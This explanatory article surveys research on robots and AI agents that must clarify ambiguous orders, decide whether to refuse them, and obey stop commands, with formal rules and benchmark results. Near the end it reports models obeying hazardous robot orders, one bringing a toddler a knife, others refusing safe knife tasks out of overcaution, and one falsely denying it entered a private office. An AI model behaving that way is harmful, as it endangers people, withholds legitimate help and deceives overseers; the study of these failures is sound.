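Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a wheeled robot in an office kitchen. The robot had the right plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but finished the job only 76% of the time because its movements sometimes failed. Without help, it had the right plan 62% of the time. It asked for help in 67% of trials, while a simpler method that planned equally well asked in 81%. In another test, an arm sorted toy food over several steps and needed help at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers made these orders ambiguous on purpose, so a robot at home would have less to ask about. Still, people who had to answer questions about two-thirds of their orders might prefer to do the work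 themselves.

### How often software agents notice the gap

A software agent usually has only text to go on. It can search files and web pages for details the user left out, but this doesn't help if the user hasn't made clear what they want.

Models can often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to look for one. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models questions such as "Who was the president?", which has no answer without a year. Most of the models correctly labeled well over half of the ambiguous questions, though they also labeled many clear ones ambiguous. When the researchers simply asked the questions, no model asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. The models were old, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the best. Newer agents have a similar weakness.

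In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as places, dates and technical terms from research questions, then gave the questions to three agents that search the web and write long reports. On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18% of runs, depending on the set of questions, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. In most runs the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Scores for meeting the user's original needs fell by 26 to 65%.

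The citations were as accurate as before, which makes this failure hard for a user to spot. One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, one agent gave a sourced answer that was mostly about people coughing up blood from their lungs.

Whether an agent asks a question depends partly on its harness. Ji and colleagues gave agents software maintenance tasks and found that Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness, but in 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. They suspect that Codex makes asking an obvious option, though they didn't test this. The model also matters. In OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38.3%.

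### How much asking helps

Nobody answered the questions that Huang and colleagues' agents asked. To estimate what would have happened with answers, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average on the complete version of the task.

| Problem with the instructions | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | |
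| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous limits | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing limits | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates assume that the answer supplies everything missing, so they are probably too high for the questions the agents asked. The gain is largest when the goal is missing and smallest when limits are missing. An agent that hasn't been told the goal can't continue, so it has an obvious reason to ask, but one that hasn't been told the limits can finish the job without running into a problem and seldom asks whether it should.

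In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for asking questions and had another model answer as the user. Without the tool, agents completed between 39% and 47% of one set of tasks with missing details in at least one of three attempts. The tool raised this by 21 to 32 percentage points. The agents used it in at least half of their runs, and GPT-5.2 used it in 97%. Most users would see smaller gains, because the researchers deliberately chose many tasks that agents had failed without the missing detail.

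GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but gained less from each one, scoring 0.07 per question on the researchers' measure of efficiency, compared with 0.17 for Claude.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes a good question by shortening software bug reports and letting agents ask a simulated user for the missing details. The answers raised success by up to 74% relative to working without them. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and then asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked six and learned only slightly more. DeepSeek-v2 asked about technical details that a user often wouldn't know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) likewise separates whether the user can answer a question from whether the information would be useful. A robot should also look for the answer itself before asking, for example by checking the cupboards before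 it asks where the plates are.

### Do newer models ask more, or guess better?

Some newer models are better both at asking questions and at working without answers, but there is no steady trend. Vijayvargiya and colleagues told agents that they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked no questions for 81% of the shortened reports, compared with 44% for its successor, Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 also worked better without answers, because it searched the code more thoroughly and tried several solutions. Qwen 3 Coder, which is similarly good at programming, never asked, even when the researchers told it that asking was critical.

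When Pu and colleagues tested models on incomplete code-fixing tasks, asking helped more than being better at guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the tasks with or without a tool for asking questions, and when it had the tool it asked in only 11% of runs. GPT-5.2 solved 69% without the tool, but when it had the tool it asked in 81% of runs and solved 91%.

How well a model follows complete instructions is a poor guide to how well it works out what was left unsaid or judges when to ask. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best of the five models when the instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth on average when details were missing. None of these studies tested the GPT-6 models, which may behave differently.

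### When a question is worth the interruption

A question costs the person time and attention, and a wrong act costs whatever it takes to put right. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's best guess is correct, $W$ the cost of acting on a wrong guess and $Q$ the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is better on average when

$$(1-p)\,W > Q$$

In the soup example, the best guess had a probability of 0.55. Suppose that a question takes half a minute of the cook's time. If the order was "Bring me the soup", a wrong guess means a second trip to the fridge, which takes about a minute. The expected loss from guessing is $0.45 \times 1 = 0.45$ minutes, slightly less than the time a question takes, so the robot should just bring the lentil soup. If the order was "Throw out the old soup" and making a new pot would take 40 minutes, the expected loss is $0.45 \times 40 = 18$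 minutes, so the robot should ask. It should throw soup out without asking only if it is more than 98.75% sure.

KnowNo would treat both orders alike because its threshold depends on how often the robot is allowed to be wrong, not on how serious each mistake would be. A developer could address this by setting a stricter target for acts the robot can't undo.

Not every answer settles the matter. If a question would raise the chance of being right from $p$ to $p'$, the rule becomes

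$$(p'-p)\,W > Q$$

A vague question, or one the person can't answer, leaves $p'$ close to $p$, so it isn't worth asking even when a mistake would be serious.

Current agents don't follow this rule very well. Ji and colleagues gave agents the same tasks in two settings, one where a mistake would stay contained and one where it would spread through a live system that many people shared. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs in the first setting and 64.0% in the second. They did ask more when the order left the target unclear, perhaps because an unclear target suggests a specific question, such as "Which branch should I delete?", while a dangerous setting only gives a reason to be careful. Even so, they often guessed at unclear targets. When they acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time if the order named its target exactly, but only 8.6% of the time with the vaguest targets.

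Agents adjust how often they ask questions when told how disruptive an interruption would be. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a failure. Over 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Its average progress on the tasks was 64.9% with the waiting user and 56.0% with the executive, so it took about five extra questions to gain the equivalent of one finished task. Those questions are worth answering if the task would take the user an hour, but not if it would take two minutes.

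Instead of asking, a robot can sometimes make a mistake less harmful. It could set both soups on the counter and let the cook decide at a convenient moment. It could also announce "I'm throwing out the lentil soup" and wait a few seconds for an objection. Wen and colleagues found that the scores of their agents' reports usually fell further when the agents stated an assumption than when they noticed nothing, though the agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the question was especially vague. Their users would also have read the assumption only after the agent had finished, whereas the cook can object before the robot throws out the soup.

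## Deciding whether to carry out the order

When the cook answers "The lentil soup", the robot can identify what to throw out, but it still has to accept or reject the order. This stage is called strong uptake. Briggs and Scheutz proposed five felicity conditions that should hold before a robot accepts an order.

| Condition | What the robot has to work out | A refusal that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does it know how to do this? | "I don't know how to descale a kettle." |
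| Capacity | Is it physically able to, now or ever? | "My gripper is jammed." |
| Priority and timing | Can it do this right now? | "I'm draining the pasta. Give me two minutes." |
| Social role | Does its role oblige it to do this for this person? | "Only the owner can change the alarm code." |
| Permissibility | Would this violate a moral or social rule? | "There's a child's hand on that shelf." |

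The first three conditions are uncontroversial, though they can be hard to check. A robot that doesn't know how to do something may be able to learn, so it should also work out who could teach it and whether the person who gave the order would wait while it learns. Capacity covers temporary faults and permanent limits, and the person needs to know which applies. Bad timing is usually a reason to postpone a job rather than refuse it.

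*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, illustrates social role with three robots that obey when they shouldn't. One follows a stranger down the street at the stranger's request. Another leaves the common area of a care home, where it is supposed to stay, to help a resident in their room. The third, asked by a contractor for "one more plank," rips a board off the neighbor's fence. The contractor is entitled to ask for planks, so the third mistake is about what the order permits rather than who gave it.

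An order can be impermissible because it would harm people or needlessly damage property, the environment or the robot. If someone orders a robot to walk off a cliff, an objection alerts them if they made a mistake, and it may save the robot's owner from a loss if they meant harm.

### The rules for role and safety

Briggs and Scheutz wrote the last two conditions as rules of logic. Let $\alpha$ be the robot, $\beta$ the person and $\varphi$ the result that the person wants. The main rule is

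$$\text{obl}(\alpha,\varphi) \land \neg\,\text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi) \Rightarrow \text{goal}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

The robot adopts $\varphi$ as a goal if it is obliged to achieve $\varphi$ and doesn't have permission to leave it undone.

Obligations come from roles. A supervisor can oblige the robot to do anything except what only an administrator may order, and an administrator can oblige it to do those things:

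$$\text{want}(\beta,\varphi) \land \text{isSuperiorOf}(\beta,\alpha) \land \neg\,\text{isAdminGoal}(\varphi) \Rightarrow \text{obl}_{R1}(\alpha,\beta,\varphi)$$

$$\text{want}(\beta,\varphi) \land \text{role}(\beta,\text{adminOf}(\alpha)) \land \text{isAdminGoal}(\varphi) \Rightarrow \text{obl}_{R2}(\alpha,\beta,\varphi)$$

One such obligation is enough. The rules can therefore oblige the robot to open a window for one supervisor and shut it for another.

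Permission to leave something undone comes from safety. A goal is unsafe if it could possibly harm any agent, and every agent has permission not to pursue an unsafe goal:

$$\exists \alpha: \text{hasEffect}(\varphi, \text{possibly}(\text{harmed}(\alpha))) \Rightarrow \text{unsafe}(\varphi)$$

$$\text{unsafe}(\varphi) \Rightarrow \forall \alpha: \text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi)$$

These rules are stricter than they look. Under the main rule, a robot with permission to refuse an order always refuses, whereas a firefighter with permission to stay out of a burning building may still choose to go in. The word "possibly" also sets a very low threshold for a kitchen robot, since carrying a pot of boiling water could harm someone. A practical version would have to weigh how likely and how serious the harm is.

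The agent at risk can also be the robot itself, so Briggs and Scheutz's robot may refuse an order that endangers only itself. Asimov's laws would not allow this refusal.

The software checks whether the robot knows how to do something before it checks who is asking. If a burglar ordered the robot to open the safe, it would say "I do not know how to do that" only if it didn't know how, so he could infer from any other refusal that it did. Checking the speaker's role first would avoid this.

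### The robot at the edge of the table

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing on a desk.

1. The person tells it to sit down and then to stand up. It knows how to do both, the speaker has the authority to ask, and no rule makes either action unsafe. Each time it says "Okay" and complies.
2. The person says, "Walk forward." The robot has no information about the edge yet, so it adopts the goal. Its walking routine begins by switching on the sonar, which detects no surface ahead. The goal fails, and the software records the reason. The robot says, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."
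3. The person repeats the order. The missing surface is now among the robot's beliefs, so the safety rules apply and it never adopts the goal. It says, "But, it is unsafe."
4. The person says, "I will catch you." The robot says, "Okay."
5. The person says "Walk forward" once more, and the robot walks.

The fourth step works because of how the researchers wrote the rule about edges. Slightly shortened, it is

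$$\text{ahead(noSupport)} \land \neg\exists\,\text{exception} \Rightarrow \text{hasEffect}(\text{movedOneMeter(self)}, \text{possibly(harmed(self))})$$

The exception applies once the speaker says "I will catch you." The robot can then no longer infer that walking might harm it, so it has no permission to refuse, and its obligation to the speaker makes walking a goal again.

The robot understood the remark only in the sense that it changed the right conclusion in response. The rule doesn't cover what catching involves, whether the person's hands are free or whether the person is telling the truth. It also has no time limit, so nothing in it would make the edge count as dangerous again if the person left the room. The rule doesn't specify who may provide an exception, either.

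Accepting the promise isn't necessarily a mistake, since people rely on promises they haven't checked all the time. Suppose the walk is worth $G$, a fall would cost $L$, and the person will catch the robot with probability $p$. Walking is worthwhile on average when

$$G > (1-p)L$$

If the walk is worth \$5 and the robot \$5,000, the person has to be more than 99.9% reliable. But if the person owns the robot, the loss would be theirs, and they may be entitled to risk it.

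When an order could put somebody else at risk, the robot should check what the person tells it. If a person says, "Open the oven, I'll keep the toddler back," the robot should first use its camera to check that the person is holding the toddler. Otherwise anyone could turn off a safety rule by lying, and the rule would only protect people from honest mistakes.

### When following preferences beats following orders

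An order can meet all five conditions and still not be what the person wants. In the 2017 paper *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell asked whether a robot should then follow the order or the person's underlying preferences.

In their model, a person with preferences $\theta$ gives an order at each step, and the robot can carry it out or do something else. The person usually orders what is best for them but sometimes makes a mistake, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

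$$P(o \mid \theta) \propto e^{\lambda U_\theta(o)}$$

Here $U_\theta(o)$ is how good the ordered act would be for the person, and a larger $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. The robot uses the history of orders $h$, including the latest one, to estimate the preferences, and then picks the best act. Since carrying out the order is one of its options, it can expect to do at least as well as a robot that always obeys:

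$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[U_\theta(a) \mid h] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_\theta(o) \mid h]$$

If the person never makes mistakes, the two sides are equal and the robot should always obey.

Suppose a man prefers decaf after dinner but orders regular coffee by mistake on 20% of evenings. A robot that follows every order brings what he wants 80% of the time. A robot that estimates his preference from his past orders will soon bring decaf every evening and be right nearly every time.

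Suppose a woman also orders decaf on 80% of evenings, but she orders regular when she has to work late and never makes a mistake. The obedient robot is always right. If the other robot uses the model that suited the man, it treats her orders for regular coffee as slips and brings her decaf on the nights she needs caffeine. It is right only 80% of the time, which is 20 points worse than the obedient robot, whereas with the man it was 20 points better. The two people give the same mix of orders, so the robot can't tell which model is correct by counting them.

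The robot can make this mistake after only three orders. If it starts out undecided and assumes that 20% of orders are slips, two orders for decaf followed by one for regular leave it 80% sure that the person prefers decaf. It then overrides the order for regular.

Milli and her colleagues found in simulations that a robot does badly when its model leaves out something the person cares about, as this one leaves out working late. Including things the person doesn't care about did less harm. They also suggested a way to detect a bad model. A robot that has just met someone has little evidence of what that person wants except their orders, so it should agree with nearly all of the first few. If its model would lead it to disobey from the start, the model is probably wrong and the robot should keep obeying. They concluded that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of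 obedience.

### Obedience, refusal and guide dogs

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued in 2010 that robots are tools and that the people who build and own them are responsible for what they do. This view supports near-total obedience, because a robot that does what it is told is predictable, and responsibility for any harm is easier to trace to a person. A robot that refuses its owner's orders is applying someone else's judgment, usually its manufacturer's. The coffee example also supports this position, because the robot that second-guessed the woman was confident and wrong.

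But holding someone responsible afterward doesn't undo a burn. People also give orders without knowing all the facts, and if a robot complies silently, they get no chance to reconsider. Briggs and colleagues show this by rewriting Asimov's "Runaround" so that the robot reports it can't fetch the selenium because of caustic vapors. The engineer replies that the crew may die without it, and the robot goes. This exchange would have resolved the deadlock that Asimov's laws cause in the original story.

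The case for refusing an order is strongest when the harm is obvious and weaker when the robot has to guess whether the order will cause harm. For example, a robot that refuses to handle knives because they are dangerous can't help a cook chop vegetables.

Guide-dog trainers have a compromise called *intelligent disobedience*. The handler decides where to go and tells the dog "forward", but the dog refuses if a car is coming. The dog may disobey only when it can perceive a danger that the handler can't. It then stops or blocks the way, and the handler decides what to do next. In 2021, Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone proposed that researchers try to build a robot that could do a guide dog's job, including intelligent disobedience.

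The guide dog's compromise seems the best of the three approaches for a household robot. Milli's robot could swap one drink for another without asking, whereas a robot that behaved like a guide dog would say "You usually have decaf" and then bring whatever the woman confirmed. The compromise works for dogs because standing still on a curb is nearly always safe, but stopping can be dangerous for a robot, for example when it is holding a hot pan over a child.

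### Why "stop" is different

As with noticing an order, ignoring a real "stop" is usually worse than stopping for nothing. A result called the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and Pieter Abbeel published in 2017, shows that a robot can have a reason to let itself be stopped even when it expects to do good. Suppose an act has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of costing them 20. Acting without giving the person a say is worth

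$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$$

If the person can stop the robot and always judges correctly, the bad outcomes disappear and the value rises to 7. If the person judges wrongly a fraction $e$ of the time, whether the act is good or bad, the value is

$$0.7(1-e) \times 10 - 0.3e \times 20 = 7 - 13e$$

This is still more than 1 unless the person is wrong over 46% of the time. The advantage depends on the robot being uncertain, because a robot that was sure its act was good would see no benefit in being stopped, even if it was wrong.

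Machine-safety rules require a robot to obey a stop order regardless of its own judgment. The EU's Machinery Directive requires stop controls to have priority over start controls, and the regulation adopted in 2023 to replace it keeps this rule. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the emergency stop to override all other functions and to be available at all times. Resetting it must not restart the machine, so a person can stop a robot with one action but must reset the stop and then give a separate start order to get it moving again.

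The rules also specify how to stop, because cutting the power can be dangerous if an arm is holding something heavy. Another standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power, so it can keep holding its load. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so a robot that handles hot pans needs brakes or a grip that holds without power.

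ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, covers stopping a robot when a person comes too close. According to *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*, a newsletter article, the February 2025 revision was the standard's first major overhaul in fourteen years. It turned most of the earlier guidance on monitoring speed and distance into requirements. It also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because whether it is safe to work beside a robot arm depends on what the arm is doing.

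The distance at which a robot must begin to stop depends heavily on its reaction time. Suppose a person walks toward it at 1.6 meters per second while it moves toward them at 1 meter per second, and braking takes 0.3 seconds and 15 centimeters. With a reaction time $T$, the distance needed is roughly

$$1.6(T + 0.3) + 1 \times T + 0.15$$

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, this distance is about 0.9 meters. If the robot can't change course for 2.1 seconds, as in one of the experiments on tone of voice, the distance is about 6.1 meters, which is longer than many kitchens.

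*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests language models that direct humanoid robots. It argues that a simple monitor can enforce a fixed limit, such as "halt when a person is within half a meter", without a language model. It tests the models on such limits anyway, because a model that can't keep to a stated distance shouldn't be trusted with vaguer safety instructions. A spoken "Stop!" should also halt the robot, but a speech recognizer can miss it, so the robot still needs a stop button.

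Developers of software agents also treat orders to stop differently from other orders. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the highest priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may decline a task it objects to, but it shouldn't resist when the people responsible for it want it to stop.

### How well current systems judge orders

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, one of two Google DeepMind tests named after Asimov. It tests whether a model can recognize, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a child shouldn't be handed hot coffee. The researchers used generative models to turn accounts of real injuries and the operating limits of robots into realistic images and videos of safe situations becoming unsafe. The model has to perceive the risk, reason about it and decide when to intervene.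 In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the model views a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk of a shock and puts the last moment for intervening at 3.5 seconds.

ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, tests a model that is directing a robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities:

- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
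- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- keeping impossible or unfamiliar tasks from reaching the VLA
- asking a person for help when an order or a scene is unclear.

These cover knowledge, capacity and part of permissibility. None of them concerns who gave the order, so a model could do well on all four and still obey someone who had no right to give it.

The third ability matters because a VLA will usually attempt any instruction it receives. Parada says the test measures whether the reasoning model can predict that a task is impossible before the robot tries it. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models on two tests, one of following safety instructions and one of detecting people nearby. It also halted a humanoid when someone was close and restarted it only once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind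 tells customers in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transportation.

Other groups' tests show how rarely robots refuse dangerous orders. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes SafeAgentBench, an early test with 750 tasks. The most cautious of eight agents rejected only 10% of the explicitly hazardous ones. Newer models also rarely refused in RoboHarm, a September test described in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robot model called MolmoAct2 controlled real pairs of arms and were given five hazardous tasks. In 300 trials, the models explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused the task every time, and all the other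 combinations of model and task produced two refusals in 280 trials.

A robot that rarely refuses dangerous orders may still cause little harm, because it can fail at the tasks through clumsiness. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a test of household hazards, points out that a VLA can decline only by not acting. The test counts a VLA as declining if its gripper stays within 3 centimeters of where it started and touches nothing. A VLA might also stay still because it didn't understand the order, and the test could still count that as declining. The test is stricter for agents that can use language. They get credit only if they decline because of the danger, and stopping after the harm has happened doesn't count.

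Developers can give an agent a tool for refusing unsafe tasks, as *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) does with software agents. The agent must state why the task is unsafe when it uses the tool, and the task then ends. A similar tool would let a robot's planner refuse an order before sending anything to the vision-language-action (VLA) model, and would record the reason.

Models that respond safely to a written description of a situation can still act unsafely when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. When the situations were described in text, the models nearly always behaved safely. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers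 designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results don't estimate how often robots would fail in homes. But they show that a robot can't apply a rule against giving knives to toddlers if it hasn't recognized the toddler or the knife. In April, researchers from three universities had warned that efforts to align AI with human values were falling dangerously short in robots, according to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026).

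Robots can also be too cautious. *LEASH* (2026) tested models controlling real robot arms on two tasks that a careful person could do safely: moving a cleaver around someone's hand and handing someone a small knife. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task safely, and in many trials the robot didn't begin. In simulation, the two GPT models had rarely declined tasks involving people. A benchmark that counts only refusals of dangerous orders would reward a robot for never moving, so a fair one also needs harmless orders that look dangerous.

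### How to word a refusal

A refusal can embarrass the person who gave the order. Linguists use the word *face* for the public image that people want to protect. Refusing an order on moral grounds threatens the person's face by expressing disapproval of what they want, and it also interferes with what they were trying to do. Briggs and colleagues expected people to prefer a refusal whose harshness matched the seriousness of the request.

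One experiment used videos of a humanoid robot, Pepper, teaching two people to play the board game Battleship. One player leaves the room, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent player's wallet. The robot replies with a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke that calls the request wrong. The analysis included 58 participants, who each watched all four combinations of request and reply.

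People thought the rebuke was much too harsh a response to the hint request, and only that combination clearly made them like the robot less. There was weaker evidence that they found the mild question too soft a response to the wallet request. A robot that isn't sure how serious a request is will therefore be better liked if it errs on the gentle side. But being liked isn't the only aim. Briggs and colleagues expect that refusals will have to be short and direct when time is limited or somebody could get hurt.

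A second experiment, with 118 participants, varied the apparent gender of the robot and of the person giving the order. After a strong refusal, male participants liked a male-presenting robot more and a female-presenting robot less. People also found the robot too polite when it refused a man. Giving every robot a male voice to exploit these reactions would cater to a prejudice.

Asking a clarifying question can be worse than refusing. If someone tells a robot to take money from the wallet and the robot asks "Which wallet?", the question implies that the robot would take the money once it knew. Briggs and colleagues cite experiments by Williams and Jackson suggesting that such questions can have a bad influence on the speaker and bystanders. A robot should therefore check whether an order is permissible before it asks about missing details.

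A robot's refusal can change what people do. In an earlier experiment, participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans, including a red one that they had just seen it finish building. When they chose the red tower, the robot protested, and if they insisted, it showed signs of distress. It gave in after three repeated requests. Nearly everyone who heard the protest before the other towers were down switched to another tower, and between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot had made all its objections. A person secretly controlled the robot, so the experiment tested the effect of protesting, not the robot's ability to judge when to protest.

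A robot might be just as persuasive when its objection is mistaken, so it should give a reason that the person can check. Someone told "There is no support ahead" can look at the edge of the table and decide whether to offer a hand, but someone told only "It is unsafe" has to guess what the danger is. The reason also has to be true, and language models don't always give true ones. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.
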